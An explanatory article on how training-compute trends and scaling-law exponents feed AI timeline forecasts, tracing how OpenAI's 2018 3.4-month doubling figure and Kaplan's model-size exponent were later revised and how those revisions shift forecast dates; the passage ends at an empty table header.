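# How much weight one paper's compute trend deserves in AI timeline forecasts

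## How a compute trend becomes a forecast date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional can. Some forecasters survey researchers or run prediction markets. Others extrapolate a trend, usually in training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute suits this purpose because it has grown at a fairly steady rate for over a decade and models trained with more of it have generally performed better.

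A forecast of this type needs only a few numbers, and the forecaster often takes at least one of them from a single paper. Later researchers revised several of these numbers by correcting the fit, adding data or trying another formula, and the forecasts that used them shifted by anywhere from a few months to decades. How much a correction matters depends largely on where the number enters the calculation.

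### Distance divided by speed

The calculation resembles working out how long a journey will take. Suppose that the target ability requires R FLOP of training compute and that the largest training run so far used P. The distance between them in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) is log₁₀(R/P). The wait is that distance divided by speed:

years to arrival = gap in OOM ÷ OOM gained per year

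In his 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson guessed that 4 OOM separate an AI that could readily perform a fifth of all cognitive tasks from one that could perform them all. At an average of 0.5 OOM a year, crossing that gap takes 8 years, but the constant speed is a simplification. When he modelled human investment in more detail, including its bottlenecks, the crossing took about 12 years. When he also let AI systems speed up research along the way, it took about 5.

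Papers report growth in different units, so a forecaster has to convert them. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, or roughly 3.6/d orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI trends, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every 9 months, which is 2.5x or 0.40 OOM a year. Halving the doubling time doubles the OOM rate and squares the yearly multiple, so a doubling time of 4.5 months would mean 6.3x a year rather than 5x.

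Growth in compute alone understates the pace of AI progress because researchers also learn to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model needs a third of the compute it would have needed a year earlier, a laboratory with the same chips effectively has three times as many. Forecasters therefore work with effective compute, which Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The gain is measured relative to a reference year, which is easy to lose track of.

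The reference year affects how large the remaining compute gap appears. Epoch AI lists the training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Davidson's median guess for the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks was 10³⁶ FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 used algorithms five years newer. If efficiency tripled every year, its run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, and the remaining gap is 6.9 OOM. If efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, as Davidson cautiously assumed, the gap is 8.7 OOM. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress therefore affects both the size of the current gap and how fast it is forecast to close.

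A single multiplier may also be too simple to represent algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran experiments on the main innovations of the period and surveyed the literature for the rest. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Much of the difference seems to come from innovations that help more as compute grows. In one of their comparisons, which Ho reproduces, a modern transformer network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Effective compute is still a usable shorthand, but a multiplier estimated at one scale may not hold at another.

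### What the growth rate is made of

The speed in the formula has several components. A developer can spend more on a training run, buy more computation per dollar, train for longer, or use better algorithms. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the growth in spending. Epoch AI gives figures for the other components in an analysis of how long training runs can usefully last.

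| Component | Growth per year | Published interval | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest runs | 2.4x | 2.0–3.1x | 0.38 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.35x | 1.25–1.47x | 0.13 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4x | 1.3–1.5x | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3x | 2–6x | 0.48 |

The OOM figures add because the multiples they represent are multiplied together, but adding up the whole last column would count run length twice. Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortised cost, which counts only the share of the hardware's cost that matches the share of its working life a run takes up. A longer run therefore costs more, so the 2.4x already includes run length. Run length is a separate factor only for a forecaster who measures spending by the purchase price of the chips.

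Without run length, the table gives just under 1 OOM a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the same figure from slightly different inputs. It multiplied 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, then rounded down to 10x. It also warned that the uncertainties compound, as the table shows. If spending, price and algorithms are all at the low ends of their intervals, effective compute grows 5x a year and a gap of 6 OOM takes 8.6 years to close. If all three are at the high ends, it grows 27x a year and the same gap takes 4.2 years. Both extremes are unlikely, since the errors would all have to point the same way, but most of the spread comes from algorithmic progress, the hardest component to observe.

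A forecaster can measure the growth of training compute directly instead of calculating it from spending and price. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends 4–5x a year as a baseline, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The spending and price trends in the table multiply to only 3.2x. Trends from separate datasets need not multiply to the total, and even trends from the same dataset may not. When Epoch AI split compute growth into the number of chips (1.69x), their speed (1.41x) and training time (1.53x), the product was about 3.6x, against 4.2x measured directly. Epoch attributes the shortfall to gaps in the records, which differ from one variable to another.

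Splitting the rate is still useful because some components will last longer than others. Epoch AI argues that training runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense while hardware and algorithms keep improving, and it expects runs to reach that length around 2027. Compute will then grow about 0.15 OOM a year more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Construction times may slow growth further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to build the next increment. For a laboratory that would otherwise gain 1 OOM a year, this halves the pace. In Epoch's projection, it delays one giant cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

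### Levels, rates and exponents

The number a forecaster takes from a paper may be a required level of compute, a growth rate over calendar time, or a scaling exponent. How an error affects the forecast date depends on which of these the number is.

A required level is the amount of compute at which the target ability is expected to arrive. An error here shifts the date by a fixed amount, the error in OOM divided by the speed. At 1 OOM a year, a requirement that is ten times too high makes the forecast one year too late, whether the true wait is three years or thirty. These errors can be large. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of his own findings, Davidson gives a median of 10³⁶ FLOP and an alternative of 10³¹. That difference of 5 OOM shifts the date by five years at 1 OOM a year and by ten years at half that speed. Requirements based on estimates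 of the brain's computation, as in the 2020 forecast known as Bio Anchors, are even less certain. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that modest changes in the biological estimates can move Bio Anchors' predictions by decades.

A growth rate says how fast something rises per year. An error here stretches or shrinks the whole wait in proportion, so it does more harm the further away the target is. Years to arrival for different gaps and speeds look like this:

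| Gap | 0.5 OOM a year | 0.75 OOM a year | 1.0 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOM | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 OOM | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 OOM | 18 | 12 | 9 |

In the 6 OOM row, a forecaster at the end of 2026 would name 2038, 2034 or 2032 for growth rates of 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 OOM per year. Lowering the rate from 0.75 to 0.5 delays the date by four years, but raising it from 0.75 to 1.0 brings the date forward by only two. A symmetric error bar on the growth rate therefore becomes an asymmetric one on the date, with the longer tail on the late side.

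A scaling exponent describes how quickly a model's error falls with scale, but gives no dates. It comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates the error to the model's size, data or training compute. Part of the error, the irreducible loss, remains however large the model grows. The rest, the reducible error, typically falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is the exponent, the steepness of the line on logarithmic axes. Suppose a paper reports α = 0.10 but the true value is 0.08. The reducible error will be about 10 per cent higher than forecast after 2 orders of magnitude of extra compute and about 45 per cent higher after 8, because the ratio of actual to forecast error after n orders of magnitude is 10^(0.02n).

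An exponent that fits very well within the range of the experiments can still be a poor guide to a target far beyond it. The performance the forecaster expected after 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of additional compute actually takes 2.5 OOM, and the performance expected after 8 OOM takes 10. If compute grows by 1 OOM a year, the first forecast is six months too early and the second is two years too early. At half that growth rate, both errors double.

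A growth rate over calendar time often contains an implicit exponent relating the outcome to its inputs. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs) at which an AI succeeds half the time. In their model, the horizon's growth rate equals an exponent times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they find that a one-month horizon arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. They tested whether the exponent is constant on two model families over about four orders of magnitude and found some levelling off at the top, but they don't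 regard the test as decisive. Still, a forecaster who extends a calendar trend assumes, explicitly or not, that its inputs will keep growing as before.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can have the same structure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets its central estimate of about 6x a year by dividing the fitted slope for capability gained per year at fixed compute (0.297) by the fitted slope for capability gained per unit of log compute (0.168), then exponentiating the result. If the second slope were 0.12, the estimate would be nearly 12x. The paper's estimates range from 1x to 50x across model families, and much of that range comes from uncertainty about the second slope.

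### What a confidence interval leaves out

Papers usually print a confidence interval beside such a number. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers repeatedly computed 95% intervals from valid models, 95% of the intervals would, on average, contain the true value. This guarantee applies to the long run of intervals, so it doesn't justify reading any one interval as the range in which the truth probably lies. It also depends on the model's assumptions being true. For a trend line, the interval reflects the scatter of the data points around the formula that the researchers chose. More data will narrow the interval but, as *Re-interpreting conventional interval estimates taking into account bias and extra-variation* points out, will not correct a bias, so a large dataset can yield a narrow interval around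 the wrong value.

The formula itself may be wrong. Ho gives an example from his own work, a statistical model of algorithmic progress that made the plainly false assumption that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. An interval computed under the same assumption would not account for this possible error.

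The sample may also be unrepresentative, because researchers have to choose which models count as leading and which year the trend starts. They can at least test how much these choices matter by varying them. Epoch AI repeated its breakdown of compute growth with the top 5, 10 and 15 models and with different starting years, and found little change. The largest shift was in chip speed, which grew 1.6x a year in data starting in 2017 and 1.4x in data starting in 2018. This is reassuring about this trend, but not about trends that haven't been tested this way.

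Careful analysts may disagree even when they use the same data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the teams' recorded analytical choices explained very little of the variation. Public opinion is a messier subject than the size of training runs, so disagreement about compute should be smaller. But a team working alone would have published a single estimate and interval, which would not have shown how widely the teams' results varied.

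Finally, the paper may have measured a different kind of compute growth from the one the forecast needs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It reports slower growth for other quantities: 2.5x a year for the capacity of newly sold AI chips, 3x for OpenAI's spending on compute, 4x for Anthropic's, and 3.3x for the record for the largest data centre, which doubles every seven months. Without any algorithmic progress, closing a gap of 6 OOM takes 8.6 years at 5x (7.7 to 10 years across the interval) and 15 years at 2.5x. Even 5x may not be the right rate for so long a period, because training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only while developers give them a larger share of the chips or more months to run. Epoch AI suggests that shifting more of a laboratory's compute to training might sustain the 5x pace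 for another year or two.

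## OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling of training compute

Epoch AI's 5x a year is less than half the growth rate forecasters used in 2018. That May, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5x or 1.06 orders of magnitude a year. The post first gave 3.5 months, and later work cites both figures.

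### Fifteen systems

OpenAI's chart shows 15 systems. They run from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs of late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. They gave no confidence interval for the doubling time.

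Where it could, OpenAI estimated training compute by counting the operations in a network and multiplying by the number of training examples and passes. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips had run at a third of that peak. For AlexNet the two methods give similar results, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three. Some needed more guesswork, such as the one for Google's translation system, which OpenAI multiplied by about 32 because the production model had used far more data.

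Errors of a factor of two or three in the compute estimates have little effect on the doubling time because the total growth was so large. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months. If the AlphaGo Zero figure were three times too high, the doubling time between the two would go from 3.4 months to 3.7. The choice of systems matters more. The chart includes DQN, an Atari-playing program from 2013 that used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet. Including an unusually small system near the start or an unusually large one at the end makes the fitted line steeper.

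Amodei and Hernandez wrote that no one can tell from past trends how long a trend will last, and that cost and physics would eventually limit this one. But they saw room for several more years of growth, because the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

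### The refits

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated a doubling time of 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021 from an early dataset of 57 systems, some of which long predate 2012. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues expanded the dataset to 123 systems and found a doubling time of about 6 months. In 2024 Epoch AI tripled the number of compute estimates. The intervals below are 95% for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% for Epoch AI.

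| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5x (no interval) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 31 systems | Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5x (3.8–19.5x) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 93 systems | Sept 2012–Feb 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x (3.4–5.5x) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 16 large-scale systems | Sept 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x (1.6–2.9x) |
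| Epoch AI, all notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1x (3.7–4.6x) |
| Epoch AI, models in the top ten at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3x (4.9–5.7x) |

The current figure is close to these. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar estimate from hardware. It compares the clusters that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those due in 2026 and finds that their raw speed grows about 3.55x a year. Multiplied by the 1.4x yearly growth in run length, this gives 5.0x a year, or a doubling time of about 5.2 months. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5x a year describes newly sold AI chips and is not another refit of this trend.

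### Why the number fell

Sevilla and colleagues reran their regression on the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, using 31 systems instead of 15, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. Amodei and Hernandez's estimate of 3.4 months was therefore close for its period. Measured in OOM a year, the extra systems account for only about a fifth of the difference between that estimate and the later one of 5.7 months, and the years after 2017 account for the rest. But the interval around 3.7 months runs from 2.8 to 6.2, which includes the later value. A forecaster who thought compute had to grow by 6 OOM could have defended any wait from about five years to ten. The 2018 post relied on half as many systems and gave no interval.

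Slower growth after 2017 explains only part of the upward revision in the doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues find a doubling time of 3.7 months before December 2017 and 4.5 months after it (3.3 to 7.1, from 62 systems), but 5.7 months for the whole period, which is slower than either half. This can happen because the later trend line starts about 20 times lower than where the earlier one ends. Without that drop, the two halves would average out at about 4 months. Most of the revision therefore comes from the drop in level, as one would expect if the early data ended with a few huge systems and more ordinary ones followed.

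The huge systems were mainly AlphaGo and its successors. Sevilla and colleagues favour the view that companies began a separate line of very large models with much bigger budgets in late 2015, and that OpenAI's chart mixed the two kinds. When they exclude seven large-scale systems from OpenAI's period, the doubling time is 4.5 months instead of 3.7, and it is about the same after 2017, at 4.2 months. This explanation is plausible, but the grouping is a judgement call, because the researchers picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. They say they are not confident in the distinction, although moving the threshold changed the results little.

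They also caution against fitting trends to record-setting systems alone, because outliers dominate such a sample. A model that uses far more compute than its contemporaries keeps later models out of the sample until one exceeds it. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raises the number of record-setters since 2016 from seven to nine and shortens the doubling time from 8.5 months to 7.5. The direction of the bias depends on where the outlier falls in the data. The AlphaGo programs made growth look faster in 2018, when they were at the end of the data, but slower by 2022, when they were near the start of the most recent period.

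Epoch AI now counts every model that ranked among the ten largest when it came out, so a single outlier matters less. On this measure there was a real slowdown. Training compute at the frontier grew 6.9x a year (5.9–8.0x) in data up to the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, but 4.2x (3.6–4.9x) after 2018. With the AlphaGo models included, the later figure is 3.3x. A trend with a break fitted better than a single exponential every time Epoch resampled the data. One possible cause is that researchers could scale up early experiments quickly because they were small for the hardware available, whereas runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, but Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

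The drop from OpenAI's 11.5x a year to 6.9x comes mostly from which systems are counted, and the drop from 6.9x to 4.2x comes from slower growth. The two drops are roughly equal in OOM a year, but the slowdown's share may be somewhat larger because the 6.9x already includes more than two of the slower years.

### Five years out

Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 205,000-fold in five years, while compute that doubles every 6 months grows 1,024-fold, a 200-fold difference. The table compares both projections with Epoch AI's compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 to show which was closer. The projections start from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and give the size of the largest training run at each later model's release date.

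| Doubling time | March 2023 (GPT-4) | July 2025 (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 6 months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 9.9 months | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimated actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time overestimates Grok 4's training compute by a factor of about 160. A six-month doubling time comes within a factor of 1.5, which is very good for a five-year projection. The 9.9-month trend underestimates it by a factor of more than 20. In 2022, forecasters of frontier AI had most reason to pick this trend from the refit, since it described the largest models. But it was based on 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues had warned that its slower growth might be noise.

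The six-month rate's success also depends partly on the starting point. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling that figure every six months from October 2017 would have predicted about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4 used.

### Forecasts that used the figure

AI Impacts repeated OpenAI's figure the day after the post, in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and noted that it had not verified the calculations. In June, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman used the figure in his testimony to Congress, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive sooner than people commonly expected. He said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and that current technology allowed substantial increases for at least five more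 years, but he gave no date for AGI.

Carey attached dates to the trend mainly to show that it could not last. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, allowed for cheaper hardware, and calculated that a single experiment would cost $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, within five or six years, by 2023 or 2024. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* later projected a training run of similar cost, $233 billion, at least eight years after Carey's dates. It put that run in 2032 by simple extrapolation and in 2040 as a best guess, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

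Carey also calculated when the largest training run would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for eighteen years. The median estimate of that compute was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which OpenAI's trend would reach within 3.5 years, by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 used about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days in 2025, still below that estimate, so the milestone is at least three and a half years late. Carey did not treat it as a date for AGI, and another post from AI Impacts warned against reading OpenAI's data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems would arrive soon.

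Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, made the first public claim that the trend had broken. He added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on trend would have required a training run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3's. But Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the 3.4-month doubling had continued largely uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

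Both readings are defensible, and AlphaGo Zero accounts for most of the difference between them. Lohn and Musser's trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 used about 3,600, which is a modest miss on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude. Extended backwards, the same line is at about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times that. Lyzhov measured growth from AlphaGo Zero's peak, so growth seemed to stop more abruptly than it did.

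Lohn and Musser doubted that the trend could continue because of its cost. At the cloud prices of the time, a model on the trend line would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already, and advised policymakers to invest in research talent and not in computing power alone. An inflated growth rate makes forecast dates too early for both new capabilities and the limits to growth, which is how Lohn and Musser could draw a lesson nearly opposite to Brockman's from the same number.

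The refit by Sevilla and colleagues appeared a month later. If compute doubles every six months from GPT-3, which Lohn and Musser priced at $1.65 million, the cost passes US GDP in about 2032, or in early 2034 if compute per dollar doubles every four years. Heim reached a similar answer, warning in 2023 that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to Fortune (2024). That is almost a decade later than June 2026, though Heim estimated hardware cost and Lohn and Musser estimated cloud rental. Lohn and Musser were right that nobody could keep up a 3.4-month doubling. They also expected future progress to depend less on adding compute, but the largest known training run has since grown to more than 1,600 times the size of GPT-3's.

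## The Kaplan exponent for model size and its correction by Chinchilla

Forecasters use a compute trend to estimate how many operations developers can use for training in a given year. How capable the resulting model is depends partly on how developers divide those operations between a larger model and more training text. A model's size is its number of parameters, N, which are the values that training adjusts. The amount of text is its number of tokens, D, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, and doubling N at fixed C requires halving D.

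Every budget has a compute-optimal split, the one that gives the lowest prediction error. If the best N grows in proportion to C^a, the best D grows as C^(1−a), so a single exponent describes how the split changes with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put a at 0.73. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it at about 0.50. Researchers call the second result the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team trained to test it. The two laws diverge quickly as compute grows:

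| Extra compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Chinchilla: parameters and tokens, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 5.4x | 1.9x | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 155x | 6.5x | 32x |
| 1,000,000x | 24,000x | 42x | 1,000x |

In the two years between the papers, developers trained very large models on roughly constant amounts of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

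### How the two teams measured it

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Nearly all the runs took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. The team recorded the loss (the prediction error) throughout each run and noted which model size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the raw fit, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.88. Because such large steps waste compute early in training, the team then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with smaller steps, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

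As a cross-check, Kaplan et al. also fitted a formula for the loss as a function of model size and training steps. They used it to work out the best split of compute and got an exponent of 0.71 for model size. But both exponents came from the same training runs, so a flaw in the runs would have affected both.

Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out a contradiction in their own results. A separate set of fits implied that data must grow as N^0.74 to prevent overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training text. Combined with their exponent of 0.73 for model size, this means that data must grow as C^0.54, an exponent twice the 0.27 in their compute-optimal rule. They calculated that their laws would break down at or before about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, a 2021 model, used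 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In their first method, they trained each model size four times, with planned run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law relating the model sizes of those runs to compute. The exponent for model size was 0.50, with an 80% interval from 0.488 to 0.502.

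For their second method, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the final losses for each budget form a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best model size for that budget. A line through the nine lowest points gave an exponent of 0.49. A third method, which fitted one formula to all the losses, gave 0.46.

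They then tested the result far outside the fitted range. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, about 190 times the largest budget in the second method, but it had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent. The third method put the optimal size at only 40 billion parameters for the same budget, and the comparison with Gopher doesn't show whether 40 or 70 billion is better.

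### Where Kaplan's exponent came from

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier exponent was too high because of how the learning rate was scheduled. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, usually rises during a short warm-up and then decays towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so a loss they measured early on came from a model whose learning rate had hardly begun to decay. A shorter run with its own complete schedule would have reached a lower loss.

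The explanation was plausible, and nobody offered another for two years. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues then tested it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets, in more than 900 runs. They started with settings close to Kaplan's and corrected them one at a time.

| Change, added to those above | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
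|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size (no decay) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction concerns which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, because their results for models of different depths then fell on a single line. They also left out the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction over some 50,000 possible tokens. This layer makes up a smaller share of a larger model, so in Porian's set of models, leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 per cent for the largest and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Since C ≈ 6ND, the omission shrinks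 N and C by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this moves the points down and to the left along a slope of 1, and it moves the points for small models farthest, which makes a line with a true slope of 0.5 look steeper.

Kaplan also used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, a 5-million-parameter model should train on about 100 million tokens, so it would finish early in the warm-up. Small models therefore needed far more tokens than they should have to get past the warm-up. As compute increased from there, the best number of tokens grew slowly and the best model size grew fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the warm-up's length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

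Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run, but this change lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 with no decay, so the Chinchilla exponent was right, although Hoffmann and colleagues had mostly misdiagnosed the earlier error. The last correction was to tune the batch size (the number of tokens in each step), the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size. With Kaplan's fixed batch size, the smallest models reached their best stopping point after a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this problem and adjusted for it. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuning but put the other two errors back, they got 0.72, close to Kaplan's published 0.73.

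Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They assumed the Chinchilla law was true, rewrote it in terms of non-embedding parameters, and simulated 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. In their formula, the relationship curves at these sizes instead of following a power law. It bends near 10 million non-embedding parameters, where embeddings make up about half of all parameters, and approaches Chinchilla's slope only in larger models. They also trained five tiny models and found exponents of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

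Pearce and Song therefore attribute most of the gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of it to counting. They differ mainly because Pearce and Song explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues explain the raw 0.88, which also includes the batch-size error.

The quality of the fit would not have exposed the mistake. With Kaplan's settings, Porian's exponent on RefinedWeb has a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.85, and the line explains 99.9% of the variance, compared with 99.7% for the corrected line. All the errors were largest in the smallest models and shrank steadily with size, so they changed the line's slope without adding visible scatter. They would also have faded if Kaplan and colleagues had trained larger models.

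The corrected exponent has much better support than Kaplan's, but it isn't completely settled. Its support comes from two methods, a test at far higher compute and an independent reconstruction. However, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues found 0.52. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. Their own tuning assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased their result towards Chinchilla's, though they give reasons to think the effect is small.

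### Later dates when the forecast fixes model size

Some forecasts start from model size. A forecaster who believes that transformative AI needs a network comparable to the human brain estimates how many parameters that network would have and how much data it would need, then multiplies the two. If the data requirement grows faster with model size than the forecaster assumed, the training run needs more compute and the forecast date moves later.

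Kaplan's exponents imply that training data, D, grows as N^0.37 (0.27/0.73), where N is the number of parameters. Under Chinchilla, D grows in proportion to N. Going from 10¹¹ parameters, a little smaller than GPT-3, to 10¹⁵ would take 30 times as much data under Kaplan's rule and 10,000 times as much under Chinchilla's. The Chinchilla run would therefore need about 330 times as much compute as the Kaplan run, which would delay it by 4.5 years if compute grows 3.6x a year, or 3.6 years if it grows 5x a year.

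The best-known forecast of this type did not use 0.37, however. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the report behind the Bio Anchors forecast, calculated training compute as F × H × K·P^α. Here F is the compute needed to run the model for one second, H is the number of seconds of experience in each data point, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points. In a worked example she set α at 0.8. Cotra later wrote that she had based this value significantly on the results of Kaplan and colleagues, and that Chinchilla implied 1.0 instead. Her 0.8 is close to their overfitting rule of 0.74 and far from 0.37, so she seems to have relied mainly on the former. The choice makes a large difference to the size of the correction:

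| Data exponent before the refit | Extra compute at 10¹⁵ parameters | Delay at 3.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
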